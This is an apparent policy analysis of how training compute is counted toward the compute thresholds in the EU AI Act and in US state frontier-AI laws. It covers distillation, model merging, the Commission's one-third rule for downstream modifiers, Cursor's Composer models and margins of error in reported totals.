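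### How much compute now goes to later stages

According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers publish little about the later stages of training, so most figures since then are estimates.

| Model | Later stage or data generation | Compute relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Fine-tuning on example answers | About 1% (JRC study) |
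| OpenAI's o1 | Training to reason in steps | Probably under 10% (Epoch AI) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | About 20% (Epoch AI) |
| Microsoft's phi-4 | Writing synthetic data with GPT-4o | About 25% (Epoch AI) |

The o1 figure depends on the assumption that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o, which the company hasn't confirmed. Epoch AI describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case, because synthetic text made up an unusually large share of its data. The JRC study also gives 20% for DeepSeek-R1, but that is a share of the whole budget and would equal 25% of pre-training.

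In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. It concluded that reasoning training could soon make up most of total training compute. If reasoning training started at 20% of pre-training compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up in about three months. Growth that fast can't last long, because reasoning training would soon need more chips than developers have.

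Evidence from 2026 puts a limit on the total training compute of some models but doesn't show how that compute was divided among the stages of training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports his clarification that this includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Neither account mentions synthetic data. So some frontier models fall below the American threshold even with the later stages included. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June.

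Later training stages seem to improve performance more per operation than pre-training does, at least on some tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. Part of o1's lead comes from reasoning for longer before it answers, which uses compute after training.

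Broader but weaker evidence comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the timing alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

A FLOP total counts a reinforcement-learning operation the same as any other, so it may understate what a model trained with reinforcement learning can do. A measure based only on pre-training would leave out reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about pre-training loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed as one basis for limits on new models.

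### Distillation and the teacher's share

A teacher model can provide finished text or its probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the text. Both take about the same amount of computation per token, but the JRC study treats them differently. In the worked example, it leaves out the 8×10^24 FLOP that the larger model used to generate text. If the larger model had instead processed 10 trillion tokens of existing text and recorded its probabilities, the study would count the same 8×10^24 FLOP, and the total would be 1.52×10^25.

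The study's reason is that such predictions are specific to the model in training. This is true when the teacher responds to the student's own attempts, but a developer can also store a teacher's predictions for a fixed text and use them for any student with the same vocabulary. The JRC study lists distillation among its unresolved problems.

Counting the compute used for teachers' predictions could put Llama 3.2 1B above the threshold for a general-purpose model. Without it, the model's total is 6.6×10^22 FLOP under 6PD. Meta spent 86,000 chip hours on the teachers' predictions for this model and its larger sibling, which would be about 9×10^22 FLOP at 30% utilisation. Assigning half of that to the 1B model would raise its total to 1.1×10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold. Whether this compute counts depends on whether a teacher's prediction "directly" contributes to a parameter update,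 and the Commission hasn't explained whether it does.

Epoch AI's larger objection is that counting only the compute used to train the student leaves out the teacher's training, which accounts for most of the computation behind the student's abilities. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute. Meta later distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI makes similar arguments about synthetic data and reward models, and points out that developers now use models to create whole training environments, with tasks, tools and scoring rules.

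Under the Commission's general rule, a provider would apparently have to count the compute used to run reward models and teachers, but not the compute used to train them. Epoch AI therefore overstates the omission when it describes the compute for reward models as entirely unaccounted for. In the worked example, the uncounted training took 3.6×10^25 FLOP, five times as much as training the new model.

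In practice, nobody knows how to assign a student model its share of the teacher's training compute. According to the JRC study, even if developers disclosed everything about their teacher models, regulators would still have to work out how much the teacher's training improved the data it produced. And if they could measure the improvement in the student, they would have no way to convert it into a number of operations.

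Simple formulas for assigning a teacher model's training compute to its students give absurd results. If every student were assigned the teacher's full 3.6×10^25 FLOP, a tiny model that a hobbyist trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would exceed the European threshold. Dividing the compute equally among students would change every existing student's total whenever someone trained another. Dividing it by the number of tokens produced would assign almost all of it to ordinary users if the teacher also powered a popular chatbot. Models trained on web pages would also be a problem, because many pages now contain text from large models.

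Epoch AI only raises the question of whether a smaller "student" model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model that wrote its data. The reply is a good reason to leave the teacher's training out of the total, but leaving it out doesn't make the student any less capable. A regulator worried about capable students needs another way to cover them, such as the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

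### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried another approach in 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The second definition depended on whether the teacher was a frontier model, so nobody had to calculate the teacher's share of the compute.

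The JRC study estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. At that price, $5 million buys about 7×10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have covered student models trained with as little as about a fourteenth of the compute threshold for other models. The amount of compute that $5 million buys would have grown as computing became cheaper.

The New York State Senate's original text of the clause defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition covered synthetic text as well as probabilities, but it seems to have left out student models as large as their teachers and those trained by reinforcement learning on a teacher's scores. It also gave no test for when capabilities were similar.

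The amending bill, S. 8828, removed the clause when it replaced the whole article with a new one, whose definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the clause and the $100 million cost threshold. When the law takes effect in January 2027, a distilled model will be a frontier model only if its own total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

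### Merging and reusing trained weights

The Commission counts the compute used to train an earlier model if a developer builds on its weights, but not if the developer only trains a new model on its outputs. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP. If it copies the weights and trains them further with 10^24 FLOP, the new model's total is 1.3×10^25 FLOP. If it instead starts with random weights and uses 5×10^24 FLOP to train a student on the old model's outputs, the total is 5×10^24 FLOP plus the compute used to produce those outputs.

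The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which probably refers to models that learn from their own outputs. Read literally, this phrase would let a provider exclude a model's pre-training by calling the model its own parent. The Commission can't have meant this, because it also requires providers to count the training of any weights they reuse.

The simplest kind of merging, already common practice, averages several saved versions from a single training run. Each version builds on the one before, so the JRC study counts only the additional training between them. Compute is harder to count when the merged models were trained differently. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6×10^24 FLOP, makes ten copies, trains each on a different subject with another 5×10^23 FLOP, and then averages their weights. Adding up the ten models' totals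 gives 6.5×10^25 FLOP, but this counts the base ten times. The JRC study counts it once, for a total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The Commission only requires providers to include the training of the combined weights, but it is sensible to read this as counting the base once, because the chips performed those operations only once.

The developer could also turn the ten copies into the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. For mixtures built from trained models, the JRC study recommends counting only the largest total of any one component. Here that is 6.5×10^24, which is below the European threshold, whereas averaging the same copies produces a model above it. The study justifies using the maximum by arguing that combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. But it says much the same about averaging, where it still adds up the compute.

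The gap can be even larger with unrelated models. Ten models trained with 9×10^24 FLOP each have a sum of 9×10^25 FLOP and a maximum of 9×10^24. The JRC study notes that developers could hide compute under the maximum rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. It reports no evidence of this and describes the rule as practical for now, but suggests that regulators may have to switch to the sum. The Commission chose the sum from the start, which is harder to exploit but can overstate what the combined model can do.

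The Frontier Model Forum treats combined models as one model, and counts all their compute, if the developer trains them together. A chatbot and a safety filter that have never trained together remain two models, even if users see them as one product. The JRC study similarly doesn't add up the compute of models that work side by side but keep their own weights. A model made by averaging other models' weights, without further training, fits neither of the Forum's categories, because it is a single network that nobody has trained as a whole.

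The American laws have no specific rule for merging. They count material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which could include merging. The singular "model" suits a developer that continues training one base model, but it gives little guidance when a developer merges ten.

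## When a modified model is a new model

To compare a training total with a threshold, one must first decide which model the total belongs to. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, copies it, and trains one copy for chat and the other for programming, using 1.5×10^24 FLOP on each. If the copies count as two models, each has a total of 9.5×10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. If they count as two versions of one model, the total could be 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just above it.

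### Why a threshold needs a rule for identity

This question arises for many ordinary products. Companies sell several sizes of model under one name, and a chatbot may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. If the three models behind a chatbot took 6×10^24, 3×10^24 and 2×10^24 FLOP to train, their combined training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, although no single model's does. Online services also update their models without renaming them, so small additions can add up to a large one.

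Modifications by other developers are harder to deal with. If every fine-tune counted as a new model and inherited the base model's compute, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a large open model for an afternoon could have to run the same safety tests as the company that built it. But a rule that never counted fine-tunes would let a company triple the total compute used to train someone else's model without taking on any legal obligations.

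*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) compares the question of when a modified model becomes a new one to the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after someone replaces all its parts. It concludes that there is no objective answer, so regulators have to choose one.

### Updates by the original provider

In the EU, whether a modified model counts as a new model depends mainly on who modifies it. According to the European Commission, a model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts. Everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle, as is work that others do on the provider's behalf. The law firm Orrick, in its summary *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), interprets this to mean that further development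 by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

The provider can therefore keep one set of documentation up to date instead of starting again with each release, but it also has to keep a running total of training compute. If a model starts at 9×10^24 FLOP and each monthly update adds 10^23, the eleventh update takes it over the European threshold, and the provider must notify the Commission once it can foresee this. Some updates add nothing to the total. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that better prompts, or a feature that remembers facts about a user, change the model's input but not the model.

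The lifecycle rule can also delay a provider's duties. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. A version released in 2026 would keep the later deadline if it builds on the old pre-training run, but a competitor's model trained from scratch in 2026 would not get it.

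The guidelines are less clear about how to count the two copies in the opening example, because they don't cover branches. Chat training contributes nothing to the programming copy's capabilities, which favors separate totals of 9.5×10^24 FLOP each. But the Commission also says that later development does not create new models, which favors a single total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP for both.

A chatbot that routes between models is an easier case, because the AI Act distinguishes an AI system from the models inside it. The duties for general-purpose models apply to each model separately, so the provider has no reason to add up the models' training compute. Models of different sizes normally have separate pre-training runs and so separate lifecycles. Distilled models may be an exception, since the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next.

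For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act uses a different test, substantial modification, which is met when an unplanned change affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that moves into a high-risk category when someone repurposes it. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this test would work for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. They also doubt that providers will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior.

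### The one-third rule

The Commission calls a company that changes someone else's model a downstream modifier. Recital 97 of the AI Act accepts that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when. In the Commission's view, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether

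M > C/3,

where M is the training compute used for the modification and C is the training compute of the original model.

The Commission chose a ratio because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Under the 6PD formula, the number of parameters cancels out if the modifier trains all of them, so the test compares amounts of data. Someone who modifies a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to become a provider.

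Developers often keep C secret. If the modifier doesn't know it and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces C with 10^25 for an original model with systemic risk and with 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The table applies these fallback values to five hypothetical models.

| Original model | Line if the modifier knows C | Line if it cannot know or estimate C |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10^23 FLOP, no systemic risk | 1.7×10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |
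| 9×10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3.0×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 1.1×10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 3.7×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 3.3×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 4×10^24 FLOP, designated as having systemic risk | 1.3×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 |

The threshold for a new model is usually lower when C is unknown, by a factor of 90 in the second row, though the last row is an exception. A modifier therefore usually has a good reason to estimate C. The fallback threshold is also a hundred times higher for an original model just above 10^25 than for a nearly identical one just below it.

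It can also be unclear what counts towards M. For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower definition of training compute, which may exclude the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Suppose the original model took 8×10^24 FLOP to train, and a modifier uses 2×10^24 FLOP to update its parameters and 10^24 FLOP to generate such attempts. M is 25% of C without the attempts and 37.5% with them. The guidelines also refer readers to the wrong paragraph for the definition.

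If the original model has no systemic risk, the documentation, copyright policy and training data summary of a modifier who exceeds the threshold need to cover only the modification. If the original model does have systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties, because the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

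Some customers fine-tune a model through the original provider's online service and never hold the weights. The Commission assesses case by case who counts as the modifier, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the result remains the same model regardless of M.

### Small changes and chains of modifiers

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The threshold is high, but three cases show that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model.

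| Modification | Compute added, relative to the original model | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning of Tülu 3 405B | About 0.001% | Average of several tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 20% | Mathematics competition score rose from about 16% to 71% |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2 | About 300% | Coding score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 |

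The tests differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. But DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took a model that was weak at competition mathematics and made it strong, and the same training done by another company would have fallen well below the one-third threshold.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took only about 1% of its pre-training compute, yet this kind of training teaches a model to follow instructions instead of just continuing a text. With the same amount of compute, a modifier could train a model to comply with dangerous requests that its developer had taught it to refuse. The Commission could still argue that this significantly changes the model's systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but the FAQ presents that figure as the condition.

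Several companies can also modify a model in turn. If three each add 30% to the total compute they receive, the final model has 1.3³ ≈ 2.2 times the original compute. None of them exceeds the one-third threshold if each compares its own training compute with that of the model it received. Eight companies that each added just under a third could multiply the compute almost tenfold.

The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" is the one a company received or the first in the chain. If it is the first in the chain, the three companies add 30%, 39% and 51% of its compute, so the second and third would become providers. This reading has some logic, because if the first company's work didn't create a new model, the second company is still modifying the original one. Even so, three companies could each add 30% of the first model's compute, bringing the total to 1.9 times the original,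 without any of them crossing the threshold.

A single modifier can also take a model over the systemic-risk threshold without becoming responsible for it. Suppose the modifier adds 2×10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9×10^24. The total is 1.1×10^25, but the modifier has added only 22% of the original compute and is not a provider under the one-third rule. The original provider's model remains at 9×10^24. If the original provider had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

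### Preceding models in the American laws

California, New York and Illinois have no one-third rule. Their counting clause adds the compute a developer uses for its own modifications to the compute of the original training run. If one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and another modifies it with 2×10^25 more, the modified model has a total of 1.1×10^26 operations and is a frontier model. A model that already exceeds 10^26 remains a frontier model after any amount of fine-tuning.

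Whether the second company has duties is less clear. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, the second company isn't a frontier developer because it did not use that much. The first company isn't one either, because its own model stayed below the threshold, so the frontier model would have no frontier developer. A regulator could reply that the definition refers to the counting clause, which includes the original run. But that reading would also cover a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

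California handles a developer's own updates differently from the EU. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute doesn't define how much change makes a modification substantial.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is a rare public example of a modifier far above the one-third threshold. It released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without disclosing the base model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that outsiders identified the base within hours as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), adding that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership.

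Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base and the rest from Cursor's training. On those figures, M is about three times C, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company used that compute first to continue pre-training on mostly code, then for reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, updating all the parameters. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7 for Composer 2, a gain of 8.6 points. Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points.

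Robinson didn't specify whether "compute" meant operations, chip hours or money, or whether it included generating the model's practice attempts. Neither question is likely to change the result, because Cursor's countable share would have to shrink by 89% to fall below a third of the base model's compute. Even if all of that share went to reinforcement learning and 77% of it to generating attempts, as happens when a developer trains on only one in ten tokens, the remainder would still be about 70% of the base model's compute.

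Cursor has not published a total in FLOP, but a rough estimate is possible. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens according to Digital Applied (2026), which gives

6 × 32×10^9 × 15.5×10^12 ≈ 3.0×10^24 FLOP.

Moonshot then trained the model further to make K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the next Composer model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (saved set of weights). BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads an accompanying chart as attributing 7.5% of the compute to Kimi K2, 7.5% to K2.5 and 85% to Cursor. If the two Kimi stages used equal compute, the K2.5 checkpoint took about 6.0×10^24 FLOP in total.

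| Model | Compute behind the base | Added by Cursor | Total | Added compute divided by base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 6.0×10^24 | 1.8×10^25 | 2.4×10^25 | 3.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 6.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^25 | 4.0×10^25 | 5.7 |

These totals depend on one website's reading of a chart, so they could easily be off by a fair amount. But even if the base took only 3.0×10^24 FLOP, Composer 2 would total 1.2×10^25, still above the European threshold. Kimi K2.5 would be below it in either case.

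If Cursor offers these models in the EU, it would therefore be the provider of new models that the AI Act presumes to have systemic risk, although their base model is not presumed to have it. This follows from Article 51(2) and the Commission's rule that a provider must count the compute behind any weights it reuses. It does not follow from the Commission's section on modifiers and systemic risk, which covers only original models that already have systemic risk.

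Cursor could plausibly object that a coding specialist isn't a general-purpose model, but the objection isn't strong. The Commission does exclude models that can only perform a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. But it treats code as text, and Cursor's report describes a model that also answers questions, writes plans and monitors long-running jobs. If the objection failed, Cursor would have to publish a summary of the data it used for the modification, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists as undisclosed for Composer 2.5.

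Whether further training creates a new model can depend on who does it. Moonshot apparently doubled the compute between K2 and K2.5, yet the two are the same model under the lifecycle rule. If another company had done the same training, it would have used three times the one-third threshold. It is also unclear whether Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are one model or two, because both start from Kimi K2.5 and the Commission dates a lifecycle from a large pre-training run, which Moonshot carried out.

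Neither Composer model comes close to the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Cursor's next model may exceed it. The company is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the total would be about 4×10^26 FLOP. Because the model is trained from scratch, nobody would have to decide whether it is a new model or a modified one. Cursor has another reason to stop using Kimi. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

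### Quantized copies

Packing can make a quantized file appear to hold a smaller model, but the copy's legal status depends on who made it and how. When the original provider quantizes its own model, the copy is part of the original model's lifecycle. The Commission explicitly mentions quantization in this context.

The guidelines don't cover copies made by others, so the ordinary test for modifiers applies. Suppose someone compresses Llama 2 7B and runs a million tokens through it to choose good rounding settings. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 1.3×10^16 FLOP, roughly one six-millionth of the 8.1×10^22 used to train the model and far below the one-third threshold. If they retrain the model to recover lost accuracy, that training counts toward M, but reaching a third would take hundreds of billions of tokens.

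Severe quantization could still damage a model enough to count as a significant change in its capabilities, because the Commission's general test doesn't require an improvement. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that quantization usually makes models worse and may narrow the range of tasks they can do. They also find that compute, cost and data are useless for measuring quantization, so the strength of the compression is the only measure left. In most cases, though, it seems sensible to treat the copy as the same model, because recognizing a new provider for every compressed file would create a lot of paperwork for models slightly less capable than the original.

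Quantizing a model doesn't exempt it from the American laws either, because the original training run still counts. Someone who only compresses and hosts the model would presumably not be its developer.

### Measuring the change in behavior

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose judging a modified model by how much its behavior has changed. Unlike the Commission, they would apply the same test whether the original provider or someone else made the change. The EU's Joint Research Centre (2025), for which they wrote the study, announced it in October 2025, three months after the Commission published its guidelines.

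Their preferred method begins by testing both models on tasks of graded difficulty. From the results, an evaluator estimates each model's level in four broad cognitive domains. If the original has levels a₁ to a₄ and the modified model b₁ to b₄, the distance between them is

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|.

The modified model counts as new if its distance d from the original, the sum of the changes in each domain, exceeds a chosen value. Suppose three companies in turn each raise a different domain by 0.4 and leave the others unchanged. Each step has a distance of 0.4, but the final model is 1.2 away from the first, so a regulator who compares those two models will see the whole change. Pacchiardi and colleagues choose the sum for this reason, over an alternative that records only the largest change in any one domain. The regulator would still have to decide which of the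 three companies is responsible.

They also describe a second method, which compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, from earlier work by Goel and colleagues:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The evaluator calculates the observed agreement on a question by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding up the products. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

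A fixed cut-off, which Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest, could class an exact copy of a model as a new model. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong answers 0.1 on every question. Its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, and the expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, also 0.52. CAPA is therefore zero, and the copy would count as a new model. A regulator could avoid this by comparing the modified model's score against the original with the score the original gets against itself.

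The two methods can disagree. A modified model may give different answers but remain equally able overall, or it may answer easy questions as before but improve sharply at the next level of difficulty. Pacchiardi and colleagues favor capability levels because breadth defines a general-purpose model and because the result depends less on which questions the evaluator picks.

According to the study, the capability method is unsuitable for detecting improvements limited to a few specific tasks. Composer 2 might therefore still count as Kimi K2.5, even though about four times as much compute went into it. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests might also count as the same model, because its capability levels could be the same as before. Adding a measure of tendencies such as refusal would help, but the study leaves this for future work.

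Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set a value for d, which they consider a policy choice. They also don't estimate what the testing would cost, though they expect it to be moderately burdensome. A modifier would have to test both models and would learn only after training whether it had become a provider, whereas under a compute rule it can find out beforehand from its compute budget.

Simpler indicators might eventually replace some of the testing. The study suggests experiments such as compressing several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measuring how much their capability levels change. If the number of bits predicted the change well, regulators could set the threshold in bits. Each method of modification would need its own experiments, because the same amount of compute can have very different effects. For example, removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one.

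### Tracing a model to its base

The one-third rule and the American counting clause both depend on knowing which model was the original. In Cursor's case, that information came from a mistake. A developer known as Fynn routed the tool's internet traffic through his own server and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5", so nobody needed to examine the model itself. Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

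A regulator with access to the weights could compare them directly. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so long runs of nearly equal weights would be strong evidence of a common origin. Cursor's report suggests that reinforcement learning may leave much of the base model intact. The changes from one training step compress to a few gigabytes, while the full model would be about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. But the changes add up over many steps, and continued pre-training alters the weights further. Someone modifying a model could also reorder its internal units, which would defeat a simple comparison without changing the model's answers.

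Without the weights, investigators have only the model's answers. A measure like CAPA could show that two models make unusually similar mistakes, but this may be because they were trained on the same data or on each other's outputs, rather than because one was built from the other. Pacchiardi and colleagues designed their comparisons for pairs whose relationship is already known and give no error rates for identifying an unknown base model. A test that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated models would produce about five false matches in a search through 500 candidates. A match would give the Commission a reason to request the provider's training records, but it would not be enough to establish which base model the provider used.

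## Accuracy of declared totals and decisions close to the threshold

Even after a provider has settled which operations belong to which model, its total is an estimate. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so the estimate for a model near the 10^25 FLOP threshold could fall on either side of it. The California, New York and Illinois laws set no margin of error for their threshold of 10^26.

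### What the 30% margin allows

Providers may use any estimation method as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a provider reports R, the true total may therefore be anywhere from 0.7R to 1.3R. This range includes 10^25 whenever

10^25/1.3 ≤ R ≤ 10^25/0.7,

which means any reported total from about 7.7×10^24 to 1.43×10^25 FLOP. If the models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 13% of them would fall in this range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with roughly 9.7×10^24 FLOP of pre-training, is one example.

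Two providers that each used about 10^25 operations could report 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25, a difference of a factor of 1.86, and both would be within the margin. The margin therefore covers the average gap between the two estimation methods, which was a factor of 1.4 across the 23 models compared in the JRC study.

The Commission doesn't specify how sure a provider must be that its error is below 30%. In measurement science, a margin normally comes with a probability, such as 95%, that the true value lies inside it. If the 30% is a 95% margin and errors follow a normal distribution, a model with reported training compute of 9×10^24 FLOP has about a 23% chance of being above the threshold. If the 30% is one standard deviation, the chance is about 36%.

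The wording also leaves room for a biased estimate. Suppose a provider's engineers think the most likely total is 1.2×10^25, but the provider reports 9.5×10^24. The engineers' figure is within 30% of the reported one, since 1.3 × 9.5×10^24 is 1.24×10^25. Read literally, the margin would let providers treat the threshold as 1.3×10^25. The Commission probably didn't intend this, because it justifies the margin by saying that precise estimates are hard to obtain, and this provider already has a better estimate than the one it reported. Asking for the provider's central estimate would remove the ambiguity.

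A notification should state the total with two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it. A total of 1.04×10^25 would be rounded to 1.0×10^25, and the rounded figure doesn't exceed the threshold. The Commission expects providers to document their uncertainties, but its list of what the notification should cover doesn't include an uncertainty range.

### Guard bands and who bears the doubt

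Inspectors in many fields must decide what to do when a measurement falls close to a legal limit. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, describes a common solution called a guard band, which is a gap between the legal limit and the value at which the inspector acts.

If the speed limit is 100 km/h and a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, an officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should write a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. This margin, called a guard band, protects the driver. An inspector who tests drinking water for lead might instead require a reading well below the limit, to protect the people who drink the water.

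With a 30% margin, the same choice for the European threshold looks like this:

| Decision rule | Reported total at which the extra duties begin | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Guard band below the threshold | 7.7×10^24 | The provider |
| No guard band | 10^25 | Both sides |
| Guard band above the threshold | 1.43×10^25 | The public |

The Commission uses no guard band. It tells providers to notify it if their estimate meets the threshold, and to keep monitoring their compute if it doesn't. A provider that estimates 9.9×10^24 FLOP does not have to notify yet, although its true total could be almost 1.3×10^25, while a provider that estimates 1.1×10^25 must notify even though its true total could be as low as 7.7×10^24.

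If a provider notifies and then finds a mistake in its count that means the model stays below 10^25, it presumably wouldn't have to rebut the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, because the model doesn't meet the condition in Article 51(2).

If a provider estimates a total below the threshold but the true total was 1.1×10^25, the duties applied from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider for failing to notify. (When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties start only once it informs the provider.) A careful estimate within the margin should be a strong defence, although the guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice.

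The Commission would presumably also have to show that the true total exceeded 10^25. If its estimate had an error of 30%, the estimate would have to be above 1.43×10^25 for the Commission to be confident. The notification rule favours neither side when the total is uncertain, but in a dispute over a missing notification, the uncertainty would mostly benefit the provider.

### The first figure is a forecast

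Providers should make their first estimate of the cumulative total before they start the large pre-training run. A developer that has fixed the model's size and the number of training tokens can forecast the main run quite accurately, because 6PD doesn't depend on how well the chips perform, and slow chips only make training take longer. The forecast is less certain if the developer has instead reserved a cluster for a fixed time and will train until the time runs out. A developer that has 5,000 H100 chips for 50 days and expects 45% utilisation would forecast 9.6×10^24 FLOP. The total would exceed 10^25 if utilisation reached 50%, or if the developer extended the run by three days. Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast in either case, because developers may not decide how much to do until they have seen the pre-trained model.

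The JRC study estimates, from limited public information, that developers become reasonably certain of exceeding the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. Yet it recommends a first notification when they finalise their compute allocation, which it places three to four weeks before the run. Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know they will exceed the threshold. A provider that knows four weeks before the run must therefore notify at least two weeks before training begins, while one that knows a week before can wait until a week into the run.

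Under the study's proposal, this first notification would give the planned duration, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the basic dimensions of the model. A regulator could use these to check the arithmetic, but would learn little about risk because there would not yet be a model to test. The provider would send more detail once training was complete, and again once the model was final.

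The Commission allows the same 30% error for forecasts and finished runs, although a provider with complete logs should be able to estimate the compute of a finished run much more accurately. Its instructions on notification also don't cover runs that end early. If a provider forecasts 1.1×10^25, notifies the Commission and then stops at 9×10^24, it is unclear how the provider should withdraw the notification.

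### Two estimates for each model

The JRC study would require providers to report two totals, one calculated from the hardware and one from the model's architecture. A large gap between them would give the regulator a reason to ask questions, but close agreement is weaker evidence that the totals are correct. They can still match if a provider leaves a stage of reinforcement learning out of both calculations, and they will match automatically if it uses 6PD to work out the utilisation figure for the hardware calculation.

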